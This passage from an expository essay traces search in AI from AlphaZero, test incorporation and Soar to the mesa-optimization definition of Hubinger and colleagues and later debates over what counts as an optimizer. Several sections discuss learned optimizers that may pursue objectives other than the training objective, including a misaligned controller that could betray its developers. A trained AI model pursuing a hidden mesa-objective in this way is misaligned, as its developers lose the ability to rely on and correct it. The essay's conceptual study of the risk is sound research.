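The bonus still shrinks as the program visits a move more often, but now it is also proportional to the probability the network assigns to the move. With the same figures for A and B as before, and a probability of 0.5 for each, the totals are 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B, so the program tries B. If the network assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, the totals are 0.92 and 0.66, so the program tries A.

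During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move. It then picked a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, which gave it a variety of games to learn from. Gradient descent moved the network's probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits in the search, and its values closer to the results of the games. The improved network guided later searches. In matches, AlphaZero played the most visited move.

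In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program that uses alpha-beta pruning, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero could search fewer positions because its network concentrates the search on the most promising lines. The two programs differed in their search methods, evaluation functions and hardware, so the match doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the result.

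Silver and colleagues also suggest why averaging might suit a neural network better than minimax. A network's estimates can contain large errors, and minimax passes the most extreme ones up the tree. Suppose three moves are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is 1 too high unless all three are too low, which happens in only one case out of eight. The average is also always wrong, but its errors are usually smaller and cancel out over many cases.

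### A hidden objective

AlphaZero's selection rule worked well, but its designers apparently found it by experiment instead of deriving it from a theory. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later showed what it calculates. A policy, in this context, is a set of probabilities for the available moves. The share of visits that each move receives is also a policy, and Grill and colleagues proved that it approximates the policy *y* that maximizes

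Σₐ *y*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − *λ* × KL(*P*, *y*)

The first part is the average score of a player who chooses moves with probabilities *y*. The second part is a penalty for departing from the network's own probabilities *P*. "KL" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 if they are the same. Such a penalty is called a regularizer, hence the title. Its weight, for a position with *k* moves, is

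*λ* = *c* × √*N* / (*k* + *N*)

For A and B, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, equal probabilities from the network, *c* = 1 and *N* = 10, *λ* is 0.26 and the best policy gives A 59 percent and B 41 percent. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero, so the actual shares are 8/12 for A and 4/12 for B, or 67 and 33 percent. B's share is lower than in the best policy, and AlphaZero's rule picks B next, which brings the shares to 62 and 38 percent. Grill and colleagues proved that the rule always picks a move whose share is no higher than its share in the best policy.

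The penalty matters less as the search goes on, because *λ* shrinks. With 1,000 visits and the same two scores, the best policy gives A 87 percent. The best policy therefore stays close to the network's initial policy in a short search and comes to depend mainly on the scores as the search gets longer.

Visit counts approximate the best policy only crudely when there are few simulations. Five simulations can't cover 18 possible actions, and when the search finds a promising new line late, it may need many more visits before the counts reflect it. Grill and colleagues used their analysis to address this by calculating the best policy exactly and using it in place of the visit counts. They tested this in a small version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the new version was much better with 5 simulations per step and slightly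 better with 50. The smaller advantage at 50 is consistent with the theory, since visit counts approach the best policy as simulations accumulate.

Two later papers build on this result. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) reverses the analysis by starting from a selection rule without network probabilities and deriving how to add them. Weichart applied this method to a rule that also depends on how much a move's results vary, and the new rules matched or beat their older counterparts in a range of tests.

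*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) explains the best policy more simply, as the one that makes the selection scores of all the moves equal. In our example, shares of 59 and 41 percent give both A and B a score of 0.82. AlphaZero approaches equal scores by always adding a visit to the move with the highest score.

Frankston and Howard's own program calculates the best policy at every position in the tree, working from the bottom up. It divides the simulations according to the network's probabilities, so it can lay out the tree before it has any scores. This lets it process all positions at the same depth together, which often makes it more than 40 times faster than AlphaZero's method when searching from a single position. However, it can't redirect its search toward moves that turn out well. Even so, in the three games they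 tested (Connect-4, Othello and Dots-and-Boxes), networks trained this way reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

In this program, the scores no longer influence which positions the search examines. They affect only the values the search passes up the tree and the move it recommends. The program still generates candidates and scores them, but it lacks the feedback from scores to generator that many descriptions of search include.

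The policy-optimization result also complicates the 2019 requirement that an optimizer's objective be "explicitly represented". AlphaZero's programmers never wrote down the quantity that the visit counts approximately maximize, and no part of the search computes it. The program does explicitly represent estimates of the game's result. Describing AlphaZero as maximizing its expected result is roughly right for a long search, but overlooks the influence of the network's probabilities on a short one.

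### A search inside the evaluation

At the root, these methods seem to fit the template exactly. The program lists its legal moves, scores each one and plays one of the best. It spends nearly all its effort on the scoring, and each score comes from another search, so we have to ask the four questions at two levels.

The program chooses among the moves at the root, but it can't choose freely among the positions inside the tree, because the opponent also moves. A*, by contrast, returns the path to the best goal it can reach. In the example with A and B, the best position in the tree scores 9, but it lies below B, which the program rejects because the opponent decides whether to allow that position. A researcher who found representations of many future positions and their scores inside a network couldn't predict its move without also knowing how the network combined them.

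We could instead say that the candidates are complete strategies, which specify an answer to everything the opponent might do. The 2019 definition allows this, since its search space may consist of policies. Suppose a chess program looks three steps ahead (its own move, a reply and another move of its own), with 30 possible moves at each step. A strategy consists of one of 30 first moves and one of 30 answers to each of the 30 replies, so there are 30 × 30³⁰, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, strategies. Minimax finds the best of them by scoring only 30³ = 27,000 positions, because it can choose the answer to each reply separately. It never writes out most of the strategies it rejects, so even an ordinary chess program may not have a separate representation of every candidate.

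Programmers wrote AlphaZero's tree search, so it is not learned search, and the same is true of a beam-search decoder. AlphaZero's network might also look ahead within a forward pass, but researchers would have to study it without the tree search to find out.

If a network did learn to look ahead in this way, a shallow minimax search would be easier to fit into its layers than Monte Carlo tree search. The network could score all the positions two steps ahead in parallel, use the next few layers to find the lowest score for each first move, and then find the highest of those. In Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation depends on the results of the previous ones, so 800 simulations would have to run largely in sequence. Frankston and Howard's variant, which works through the tree one level at a time, would require less sequential computation.

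| | Minimax with alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search with UCT | AlphaZero's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the candidates? | Legal moves at the root, and lines of play below them | The same | The same |
| What produces them? | The rules of the game, often with a method for ordering moves | The rules of the game | The rules, with a network that directs attention to some moves |
| What scores them? | A search that applies a separate function *f* to the last positions | A search that averages the results of playouts | A search that averages values from the same network |
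| What do the scores decide? | Which lines to skip and which move to play | Where to search next and, through visit counts, which move to play | The same, together with the network's probabilities |

Minimax fits the template well at both levels, and its scorer, *f*, is easy to replace. If we reverse the sign of *f*, the same program plays to lose. Shannon pointed out that changing the numbers in *f* would change the program's style, for example by giving weak pawns more weight. Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts fits about as well, since we could reverse how it scores finished games and leave everything else unchanged.

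AlphaZero is a less clear case because its generator has learned to favor good moves. If we reversed the values and the scoring of finished games, the network would still assign higher probabilities to moves that win. A long search could overcome this to some extent, but with *c* = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.03 after 800 simulations, so the search might never try the move that loses fastest. AlphaZero still fits the template, because it generates moves, evaluates them and chooses by the results, but its goal is stored in both its generator and its evaluation function.

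## How knowledge moves from the test into the generator

AlphaZero trains its network to propose the moves that its tree search favored, so the results of evaluating moves during the search end up in the generator. Programmers had long made similar changes by hand. Bennett and Dietterich call this "test incorporation". The programmer builds one of the test's checks into the generator, which then stops producing candidates that would fail it.

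Newell wanted to know how a method's power depends on its generality. Test incorporation partly answers his question, because moving a test into the generator makes a program faster but also ties the program more closely to one problem.

Suppose we want all the numbers from 1 to 20 that are even and divisible by 3. Here are three programs that find them:

| What the generator produces | Candidates | Checks |
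|---|---|---|
| Every number from 1 to 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Even numbers | 10 | 10 |
| Multiples of 6 | 3 | 0 |

The first program checks all 20 numbers for evenness and the ten even ones for divisibility by 3. The second counts in twos, so it only has to check for divisibility by 3. The third counts in sixes, so it produces only 6, 12 and 18 and needs no test.

Suppose we want the even numbers divisible by 5 instead. The first two programs need only a new check, but the third has no check to change and never produces 10 or 20. If we want the odd numbers divisible by 3, the second program fails too, because its generator skips odd numbers. Only the first program can handle any property of numbers up to 20.

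The third program also doesn't show what the original question was. Someone reading its code couldn't tell whether its author wanted multiples of 6 or numbers that are both even and divisible by 3.

### The test incorporation hypothesis

In 1986 Bennett and Dietterich proposed that a series of test incorporations could turn naive generate-and-test into any other problem-solving method. The starting point had to be very simple, since otherwise one could hide the finished method in it and prove the hypothesis trivially. They set four conditions:

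1. The procedure consists of one generator connected to one test.
2. Every candidate could be a complete solution to the problem.
3. The generator contains only the knowledge it needs to produce candidates.
4. The test contains only the knowledge it needs to recognize a solution.

The procedure also had to stop at the first candidate that passed, because a complicated rule for what to do next would itself contain knowledge.

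Find-one problems, such as opening the lock, meet these conditions easily. Our number problem is a find-all problem, in which the solver must return every solution. A single number isn't a complete answer, so the second condition requires the generator to propose whole sets of numbers. The test must then confirm that every member of a set is a solution and that no solution is missing. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of numbers from 1 to 20, and only the set of 6, 12 and 18 passes. Even the first program in the table improves on this naive method by moving the check on individual numbers into the generator and storing the ones that pass.

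Find-best problems violate the second condition. A test can't confirm that a candidate is the best without comparing it with the others, so the generator has to output more than an answer: it must supply a proposed set of all solutions along with each candidate.

A program usually compares each new solution with the best one so far and keeps the winner. Bennett and Dietterich derive this method from their naive one, but it works only if a candidate that has lost one comparison can never become the best later. Their counterexample is a search for the point nearest the average of a set of points. If the points are 0, 1 and 8, the average is 3 and the nearest point is 1. Adding a point at 15 raises the average to 6, so the nearest point is now 8. A program that kept only the best point so far would already have discarded it.

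If we want only the largest solution to our number problem, we can also put that preference into the order of the candidates. A program that counts down from 20 can stop at the first number that is even and divisible by 3. It rejects 20 and 19 and returns 18. This solves a find-best problem without scoring or comparing candidates.

### Finding brothers

In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett work through a larger example. A program must find all pairs of full brothers in a database that lists each person's sex and parents. The naive generator lists every combination of four people, with *x* and *y* as the possible brothers and *m* and *f* as their possible parents, and the test checks everything else.

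To put numbers on this, suppose the database contains 100 people, 50 of them male, and lists at most two parents and four children for each person. Each row of the table adds one condition to the generator:

| Condition moved into the generator | Most combinations it can produce |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 |
| *x* is male | 50,000,000 |
| *f* is a parent of *x* | 1,000,000 |
| *m* is a parent of *x* | 20,000 |
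| *m* and *f* are different people | 5,000 |
| *y* is a child of *f* | 200 |

The test still has to check that *y* is male, that *m* is also a parent of *y*, and that *x* and *y* are different people.

These steps require access to the inside of both the generator and the test. A safe's lock is a test, and a safecracker can't take a well-made one apart to find out which digits it will accept. When a program displays messages in a fixed order, the generator is the inaccessible part, so the reader can recognize relevant messages but can't make the program show them first.

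Sometimes the test also lacks the necessary knowledge. The brothers program would be simpler if it stopped looking for parents once it had found two. But the test requires only that *x* and *y* share two parents, which doesn't imply that a person has at most two.

Bennett and Dietterich derive heuristic search in a similar way, starting from a generator that extends partial solutions. Knowledge about finished solutions becomes a preference for certain partial solutions or next steps. If the preference is for steps that reduce the difference from the goal, for example, the result is means-ends analysis.

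### Why the hypothesis failed

Bennett and Dietterich rejected their own hypothesis because of hill climbing. As with the badly made lock, changing which candidates count as neighbors can change whether a climb succeeds, even if the scores stay the same.

Hill climbing assumes that a candidate with no better neighbor is the best of all. The test contains nothing about neighbors and the generator contains nothing about scores, so we can't get this assumption from either one alone. It depends on how the two are related, so somebody has to add it. We can then replace the test for "best of all" with a test for "no better neighbor", and moving more knowledge from the test into the generator leads to the usual algorithm.

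The program that counts in sixes required a similar step. Neither of its original checks contains the number 6, so we had to combine them using a fact of arithmetic before we could build them into the generator. Bennett and Dietterich concluded that a theory of methods needs both test incorporation and ways to reformulate the test.

They also found that test incorporation explains only part of the trade-off between generality and power. Generality depends as well on how easily a programmer can separate the parts of a generator. A generator that builds solutions step by step can incorporate many kinds of knowledge, while one that picks whole solutions at random has few places to add it.

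A program can incorporate some of the test's knowledge into the generator only while it is running. Dietterich and Bennett give the example of a number-guessing game in which each guess is answered "too low", "too high" or "correct". If the range is 1 to 100 and the first guess is 50, the answer "too low" removes every number up to 50 from the generator's range. By always guessing near the middle of what remains, the program needs at most seven guesses. A program that only checks whether each answer is "correct" might need 100.

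### One architecture, many methods

Laird and Newell (1983), in *A Universal Weak Method*, gave a different account of where methods come from. They kept a single program and added knowledge about the task, rather than transforming one program into another. Depending on what they added, the program could behave like depth-first search, hill climbing or means-ends analysis.

They built this in Soar, a system designed as a fixed basis for general intelligence. Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules, some of which express preferences such as "this move is better than that one". If it has no preferences for the eight-puzzle, it searches the possible moves exhaustively, depth-first. If we add rules that evaluate the resulting states, the same system does steepest-ascent hill climbing, without a separate procedure for it or a step that selects that method.

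A small amount of knowledge can greatly reduce the search. On the task of configuring a computer from its components, Soar took 1,731 decisions with no task-specific guidance. Two extra rules cut this to 243, and eight more cut it to 150.

Bennett and Dietterich objected that this explains how to combine pieces of knowledge but not how to turn a weak method into a powerful one. People still had to write the extra rules. Laird and Newell themselves expected the automatic combination to fail once the knowledge became complex enough, though they didn't know at what point. Soar's next major addition let it write some of its own rules.

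### Chunking: storing the results of search

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe a way for the system to learn from its own searches:

1. Soar reaches an impasse, such as three possible moves and no preference among them.
2. It creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, for example by trying the moves in an internal simulation.
3. When it has resolved the impasse, it creates a new rule, called a chunk. The conditions of the rule are the features of the original situation that Soar used in reaching the result, and its action is to supply that result.
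4. When those features occur again, the rule supplies the result immediately and Soar skips the search.

Suppose Soar evaluates a move in the eight-puzzle by simulating it, finds that it brings a piece to its final position, and gives it a score of 1. Soar then learns a rule that gives a score of 1 to any move that brings a piece to its final position, whatever the number on the piece, because the number played no part in the evaluation. One search therefore helps in many other situations. The same mechanism can overgeneralize if something Soar didn't examine turns out to matter.

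Such a chunk replaces the simulation but keeps the score, so Soar still has to compare the moves. Another chunk can store the resulting preference. When the same features occur again, Soar applies that preference without scoring the moves. Bennett and Dietterich regard chunking as a simple kind of test incorporation because the result of solving a subgoal becomes part of what generates later actions.

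The idea came from psychology, where a chunk is a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. In 1981 Newell and Paul Rosenbloom used it to model the effect of practice. The time *T* that a person needs for a task tends to fall with the number of attempts *N* according to

*T* = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.5, four times as much practice halves the time. The model explains the improvement by replacing complex processing with stored patterns.

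*Learning to Search* (Langley, 1985) describes an alternative to chunking. Its program, SAGE, also starts with weak methods and improves with practice. SAGE uses five heuristics to work out which moves deserve credit or blame, and creates or strengthens rules for proposing moves accordingly.

### Fifty thousand chess patterns

Newell and Simon thought that chess masters had replaced much of their search with recognition. In their lecture, they estimated that playing at master level might require around 50,000 stored patterns, along with information about what to do when each one appears. We count these patterns as part of the generator because a master who recognizes one can think of a good move without first listing all the legal moves.

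The equation solver needs only a few rules because all equations of its type have the same simple structure. Chess positions have no comparably simple description, so Newell and Simon argued that a player may need many specific patterns instead. A rare pattern can be especially informative if it is closely connected to what matters in the game.

The figure of 50,000 was a rough estimate, and Newell and Simon admitted that researchers had very little experience with programs that stored so much knowledge. According to Laird and colleagues, psychologists also used chunks to explain why masters are better than novices at reproducing chess positions from memory. Their better recall is evidence that masters store patterns, but it doesn't show how much search those patterns replace. De Groot's experiments showed that masters still examine some lines of play.

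### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, draws a related distinction for machine learning. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem when the problem arises, as Monte Carlo tree search does. An amortized optimizer learns from a collection of problems and solutions, and then applies what it has learned to new problems. In the notation of the generate-and-evaluate template, direct optimization is

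output = the *c* with the highest *V*(*c*, *x*)

Amortized optimization has two stages. Given problems *x*₁, *x*₂, … with solutions *c*₁, *c*₂, …, training looks for the weights *w* of a function *F* that minimize

Σᵢ error(*F*(*xᵢ*, *w*), *cᵢ*)

After training, the procedure for a new problem is simply

output = *F*(*x*, *w*)

The evaluation function *V* may have helped produce the solutions, but it doesn't appear in the last line. The solutions also don't have to come from a search. For an image classifier, they are usually labels that people supplied.

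To amortize a computation is to spread the time it takes over many uses. Suppose a search takes 10 seconds per problem. Collecting solutions and training a network takes 100,000 seconds, and the trained network takes 0.01 seconds per problem. The network starts to save time after about 10,010 problems. According to the *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, amortized methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than traditional ones because they use what similar problems have in common.

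A reader gave an example from language models in the discussion of a revised version of Beren's post *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*. A reward model, which is a separate network, can score a language model's answers. We can have the language model write 100 answers and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. Or we can use the scores to train the language model until it tends to write high-scoring answers at the first attempt. The first system has candidates, a scorer and a selection rule that we can identify. After training, the second system can run without the reward model.

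Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. In AlphaZero, the network is amortized and the tree search is direct. If we removed the tree search and always played the network's most probable move, the result would be an amortized player whose skill came largely from search. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Beren's post, therefore treats the two kinds of optimization as the ends of a spectrum.

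Amortization resembles test incorporation but gives a weaker guarantee. When a programmer correctly builds a check into a generator, every candidate it produces passes that check. The program that counts in sixes never produces a wrong number, even if we extend the range to a million. A trained network only approximates the solutions it has learned from and may do badly on problems unlike those in its training.

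Beren argues that this makes the two kinds of optimizer differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one will probably stay closer to its past behavior. Readers of the revised post disputed this, and one pointed out that developers can use extra computation to produce more training data. If that data includes the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, the amortized system will learn to produce them too.

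### Search in training, but not necessarily in use

Suppose we run the comparer, the maze solver that lists routes and returns the shortest, on a million mazes and train a network on its answers. The network learns to produce short routes, even in new mazes. It may have learned to recognize features of a maze and output the turns that usually go with them, without producing a second route or computing a length. Its skill would then come from the comparer's search, and it would behave much as if it were searching, so an observer could reasonably guess that it compares routes.

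Unlike the comparer, such a network has no evaluation function we could replace, so we would have to retrain it on different answers to get the longest routes.

Training on finished answers could also produce a network that searches. For some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem. Beren describes mesa-optimization as the possibility that amortized training creates a direct optimizer inside the learned function. Beren thought that a fixed number of layers would make a powerful direct optimizer hard to implement within a forward pass. A reader replied that nobody really knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs.

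## How the template reached the definition of mesa-optimization

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possibilities for those that score high. This definition closely resembles Newell and Simon's account of problem solving, but none of the paper's 35 references is by either of them. The oldest is a 1997 article about a puzzle in decision theory, the next is a 2008 blog post, and every other dated reference is from 2014 or later. None is a textbook on artificial intelligence.

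The paper's ideas about optimization came partly from two blog posts, and its examples of optimizers from three computer systems.

### Optimization measured in bits

The first post is *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wanted to measure how unlikely a result would be if it came about by chance. Count the possible outcomes, *M*, and those that are at least as good as the one achieved, *m*. Then

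optimization power = log₂(*M* / *m*) bits

As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each bit halves the set of outcomes. Only one of the three-dial lock's 1,000 combinations opens it, so opening it takes about 10 bits.

Opening the lock counts for 10 bits whether the safecracker tried hundreds of combinations, listened for clicks or already knew the answer. Yudkowsky's measure therefore involves neither a generator nor a test. One reader objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another thought that finding the highest of many hills takes a more powerful optimizer than climbing a single hill, even if both results are equally unlikely by chance. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was not meant to describe how a problem looks to one particular search method.

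This indifference to method is useful to Hubinger and colleagues, because it lets them add the bits that training contributes to those that the trained network contributes when it runs. Suppose a network faces *N* situations that each require completely different behavior. Training supplies *P* bits in total and uses *f*(*x*) of them to build a search procedure, which then supplies *x* bits in every situation. The total for each situation is

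(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Say *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With ten situations, a network without search gets 100 bits in each, while a network with 10 bits of search gets only 60. With 100 situations, the network without search gets 10 bits in each and the one with search gets 15, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the number of bits needed to build the search procedure does not depend on *N*.

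Yudkowsky had made a related point about Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the program had to optimize every game separately.

The measure helps explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer, but it can't identify one, because a network that relies on stored rules can achieve as many bits as one that searches.

### Bottle caps and livers

The paper's bottle cap example comes from the other post, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018). Filan worried about something very close to mesa-optimization. A programmer might train a controller to earn high reward without realizing that the controller was itself optimizing for a different metric, which had so far correlated with the reward. Filan wanted a definition that would let people detect this from the algorithm itself, before running it.

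In the post, Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimizes an objective if the objective scores much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this condition, because without it the water would probably escape. Filan includes Yudkowsky's approach among these definitions.

Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the bottle cap, since "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "optimizer". Filan's liver is harder to exclude. It is complicated, Filan would earn no money without it, and it's hard to think of anything else it could do that would raise Filan's bank balance much. But it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes the bank balance.

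Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that such definitions also exclude some real optimizers. We can build an example from the comparer, the maze solver that measures routes and returns the shortest. Suppose a second comparer takes over whenever the first is missing. Removing the first comparer then doesn't change the result, even though that comparer searches whenever it runs.

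Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm, but did not have one. A reader who reviewed the post credited the bottle cap with helping to motivate the 2019 paper's focus on internals. Filan also reviewed the post but was less satisfied, finding that nobody had yet developed a definition that would let people determine whether a controller was an optimizer by inspecting it.

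Demski came up with the bottle-cap example in conversation with Filan, and also gave feedback on drafts of the 2019 paper.

### Three systems that optimize

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues used AlphaZero as evidence that some tasks benefit from search at the time of use. They thought that for many tasks, training could do most of the optimization and leave the network with well-tuned heuristics. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions, because the best programs ran Monte Carlo tree search during play. They suggested that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well.

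Their concrete example of a neural network optimizer is TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) describe in *TreeQN and ATreeC*. It plays video games and works as follows:

1. The network turns the current screen into a list of numbers that represents the state of the game.
2. For each possible action, it calculates a predicted next state and a predicted reward.
3. It repeats this from each predicted state, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, it produces 4 + 16 = 20 future states.
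4. It estimates the value of these states and passes the results back up the tree, which gives a score for each action available now.

This is Shannon's type A search without an opponent, so TreeQN doesn't need to take the lowest score at every second level. It combines scores using a weighted average that favors high ones, so values of 2 and 1 give about 1.73. If it took only the highest score, training would adjust the network along only the best path.

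Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer by design, but Farquhar and colleagues write that one can also regard it as a network with tree-structured layers and no model of its environment, because its predicted states are only weakly tied to the real game. They tried to make the predicted states match the real ones, but this did not improve performance. Although programmers gave TreeQN the structure of a search, it was still unclear whether its internal states were interpretable plans.

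The third system, *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018), uses gradient descent. A simulated robot receives images of its current situation and its goal. The network starts with a random sequence of actions, predicts where they would lead, and measures how far that is from the goal. It then calculates how to change each action to reduce that distance, and repeats.

For example, a robot stands at 0 on a line, and its goal is at 3. Its random plan is to move 0.5 and then −0.5, which leaves it at 0, where the squared distance to the goal is 9. The slope of the squared distance with respect to each move is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 increases each move by 0.6. The new plan, 1.1 and then 0.1, ends at 1.2, where the squared distance is 3.24. The real system measures distance between learned representations of the images.

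Training adjusts the network to make its finished plans match an expert's actions, not to minimize this distance. The network therefore plans with one objective while training scores it on another, and these correspond to a mesa-objective and a base objective. The planning isn't learned search, however, because programmers built in the gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce such a planner by itself, and they cite other experiments in which networks with a memory learned optimization algorithms.

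### Influence or resemblance?

The examples lead back to computer chess. The 2017 preprint on AlphaZero by Silver and colleagues cites Shannon's 1950 article, Arthur Samuel's work on checkers and a 1975 analysis of alpha-beta pruning by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, but none of its 32 references is by Newell or Simon. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Knuth and Moore. Shannon's article appeared five years before Newell, Simon and Shaw began their work, so this line of influence doesn't depend on them.

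Hubinger and colleagues cite no source for their remark that planning algorithms search through possible plans and pick good ones. This is only weak evidence against Newell and Simon's influence, because authors rarely cite what they regard as common knowledge. They could have learned the idea in any artificial intelligence course. The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has a chapter on "problem-solving agents", which describe a problem in terms of states, actions and a goal and then search for a solution. This description is essentially Newell and Simon's problem space, and the textbook is the most plausible route from their theory to the 2019 definition.

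Filan's influence on the definition is documented, and so is the use of game-playing programs as models. Newell and Simon's influence is still only plausible. Their work strongly resembles the definition, and there is a likely route from one to the other, but we have no document that connects them.

### Why the definition looks inside

Hubinger explained the choice of definition in the 2021 AXRP interview. The paper addresses how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is hard to judge without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Many networks can behave identically in training. Which one gradient descent finds depends on its inductive biases, which are tendencies to favor some internal structures over others, such as simple over complicated ones. If search is a simple procedure, a bias toward simplicity makes training more likely to produce it. We can't judge how simple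 an optimizer is from a purely behavioral definition.

Filan objected that training selects mostly on behavior and that researchers knew very little about the insides of networks, so behavior might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed about training but replied that behavior does not settle the important cases, and gave an example much like the red doors.

Hubinger's objection to behavioral definitions was that they made this question difficult to investigate, not that they were wrong. The 2019 definition is therefore best understood as a working tool. Hubinger and colleagues concede in the paper that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that the lack of a formal specification makes it hard to build software that checks networks for optimization. In a footnote, they add that their ultimate concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume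 that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Selection and control

Demski responded in the same month with *Selection vs Control*, which argues that people use "optimizer" for two things. A selection process repeatedly tries options and gets feedback on them, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one attempt, and every action affects what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer toward its target and can't go back to try a different path.

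The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski thought this was not obviously the right choice, because it leaves out systems that may be quite powerful, such as plants, which achieve complicated goals without apparent search. A learned controller of this kind might also be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan to betray its developers.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program can't take back its moves in a real game, so playing the game is control, but it chooses each move by comparing many possibilities, which is selection. Efficient selection also contains something like control, because each evaluation takes computing time and the program has to choose well what to evaluate next.

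Demski could not find a sharp boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback on the options does not distinguish selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller and gradient descent often works with imperfect feedback. The ability to ignore performance along the way does not distinguish it cleanly either, because natural selection does not fit that description well.

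In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth instead distinguishes searches by whether the comparison happens in the world or in a model of it. Someone who compares rocks on a balance scale has to trust only the scale, but someone who compares the rocks' weights in a spreadsheet must also trust the entries and then pick up the right rock. Evolution is selection in the world, whereas a mesa-optimizer has to search internally.

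Means-ends analysis combines features from both sides of Demski's distinction. Like a thermostat, it detects a difference from the goal and works to reduce it, without listing alternatives. But it works in a problem space before anyone acts, so it can abandon a line that fails. We could describe it as control inside a model. *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”* describes a similar case, in which someone writes a proof one line at a time, guided by intuition, without really searching the space of proofs.

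### How many candidates make a search?

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, used "search" to mean Demski's "selection", which evaluates candidates and returns the best. Vendrov also made search a matter of degree, so that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. A program that enumerates actions and evaluates their consequences is near the search-like end of this scale, and a thermostat is near the other end because it maps its input directly to an action.

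Vendrov used this to challenge the claim that training favors search because search programs are short. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list until it is in order, but it would take far too long to run. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time is expensive. Gradient descent adjusts a calculation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 sequential steps, so any computation used for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no shortcuts to learn.

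Wentworth replied in the comments on the post that this was not what people meant by search. A general search process takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Enumerating actions can do this, but is wildly inefficient. On hard problems, people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies rather than on particular solutions.

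Vendrov agreed that human problem solvers evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, but concluded instead that their reasoning is not very search-like. Vendrov also thought Wentworth's description was too broad, since it would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves sets of linear equations by direct calculation. Another reader thought the description would even include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a few kinds of problem.

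This repeats an old disagreement. Gauss–Jordan elimination extends the method of our equation solver to several unknowns, and Newell and Simon counted the equation solver as search. Wentworth also believed that artificial intelligence historically used "search" to mean general problem solving. The General Problem Solver and Newell's interest in weak methods fit that description, but early researchers also applied the word to specialized programs, such as those for chess.

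Applying the four definitions to procedures from earlier sections shows where they disagree:

| | Hubinger and colleagues: optimizer? | Demski: selection? | Vendrov: search-like? | Wentworth: general search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Yes | Yes | Very | Yes |
| Gradient descent, many steps | Yes | Yes | Very | Yes |
| Means-ends analysis | Probably not | Mostly not | Slightly | Yes |
| Equation solver | Probably not | No | No | No, too specialized |
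| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |

Wentworth's proposal is the clearest return to means-ends analysis, although it doesn't use that term. Wentworth argued that search is recursive, and the General Problem Solver was also recursive because of its subgoals.

Wentworth also mentioned finding heuristics by relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem with some constraint removed. Straight-line distance, for example, is the length of the shortest route for a car that can leave the road. Doran and Michie's distance count for the eight-puzzle and the General Problem Solver's simplified logic problems are earlier uses of this idea.

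### Candidates that aren't solutions

NicholasKees and janus start from Monte Carlo tree search and A*. Their description of how most such algorithms work matches the generate-and-evaluate template. They then point out that these algorithms look nothing like the way people usually search. A process that reduces 2ᴺ possibilities to one does *N* bits of optimization, and they ask, more broadly, where those bits come from.

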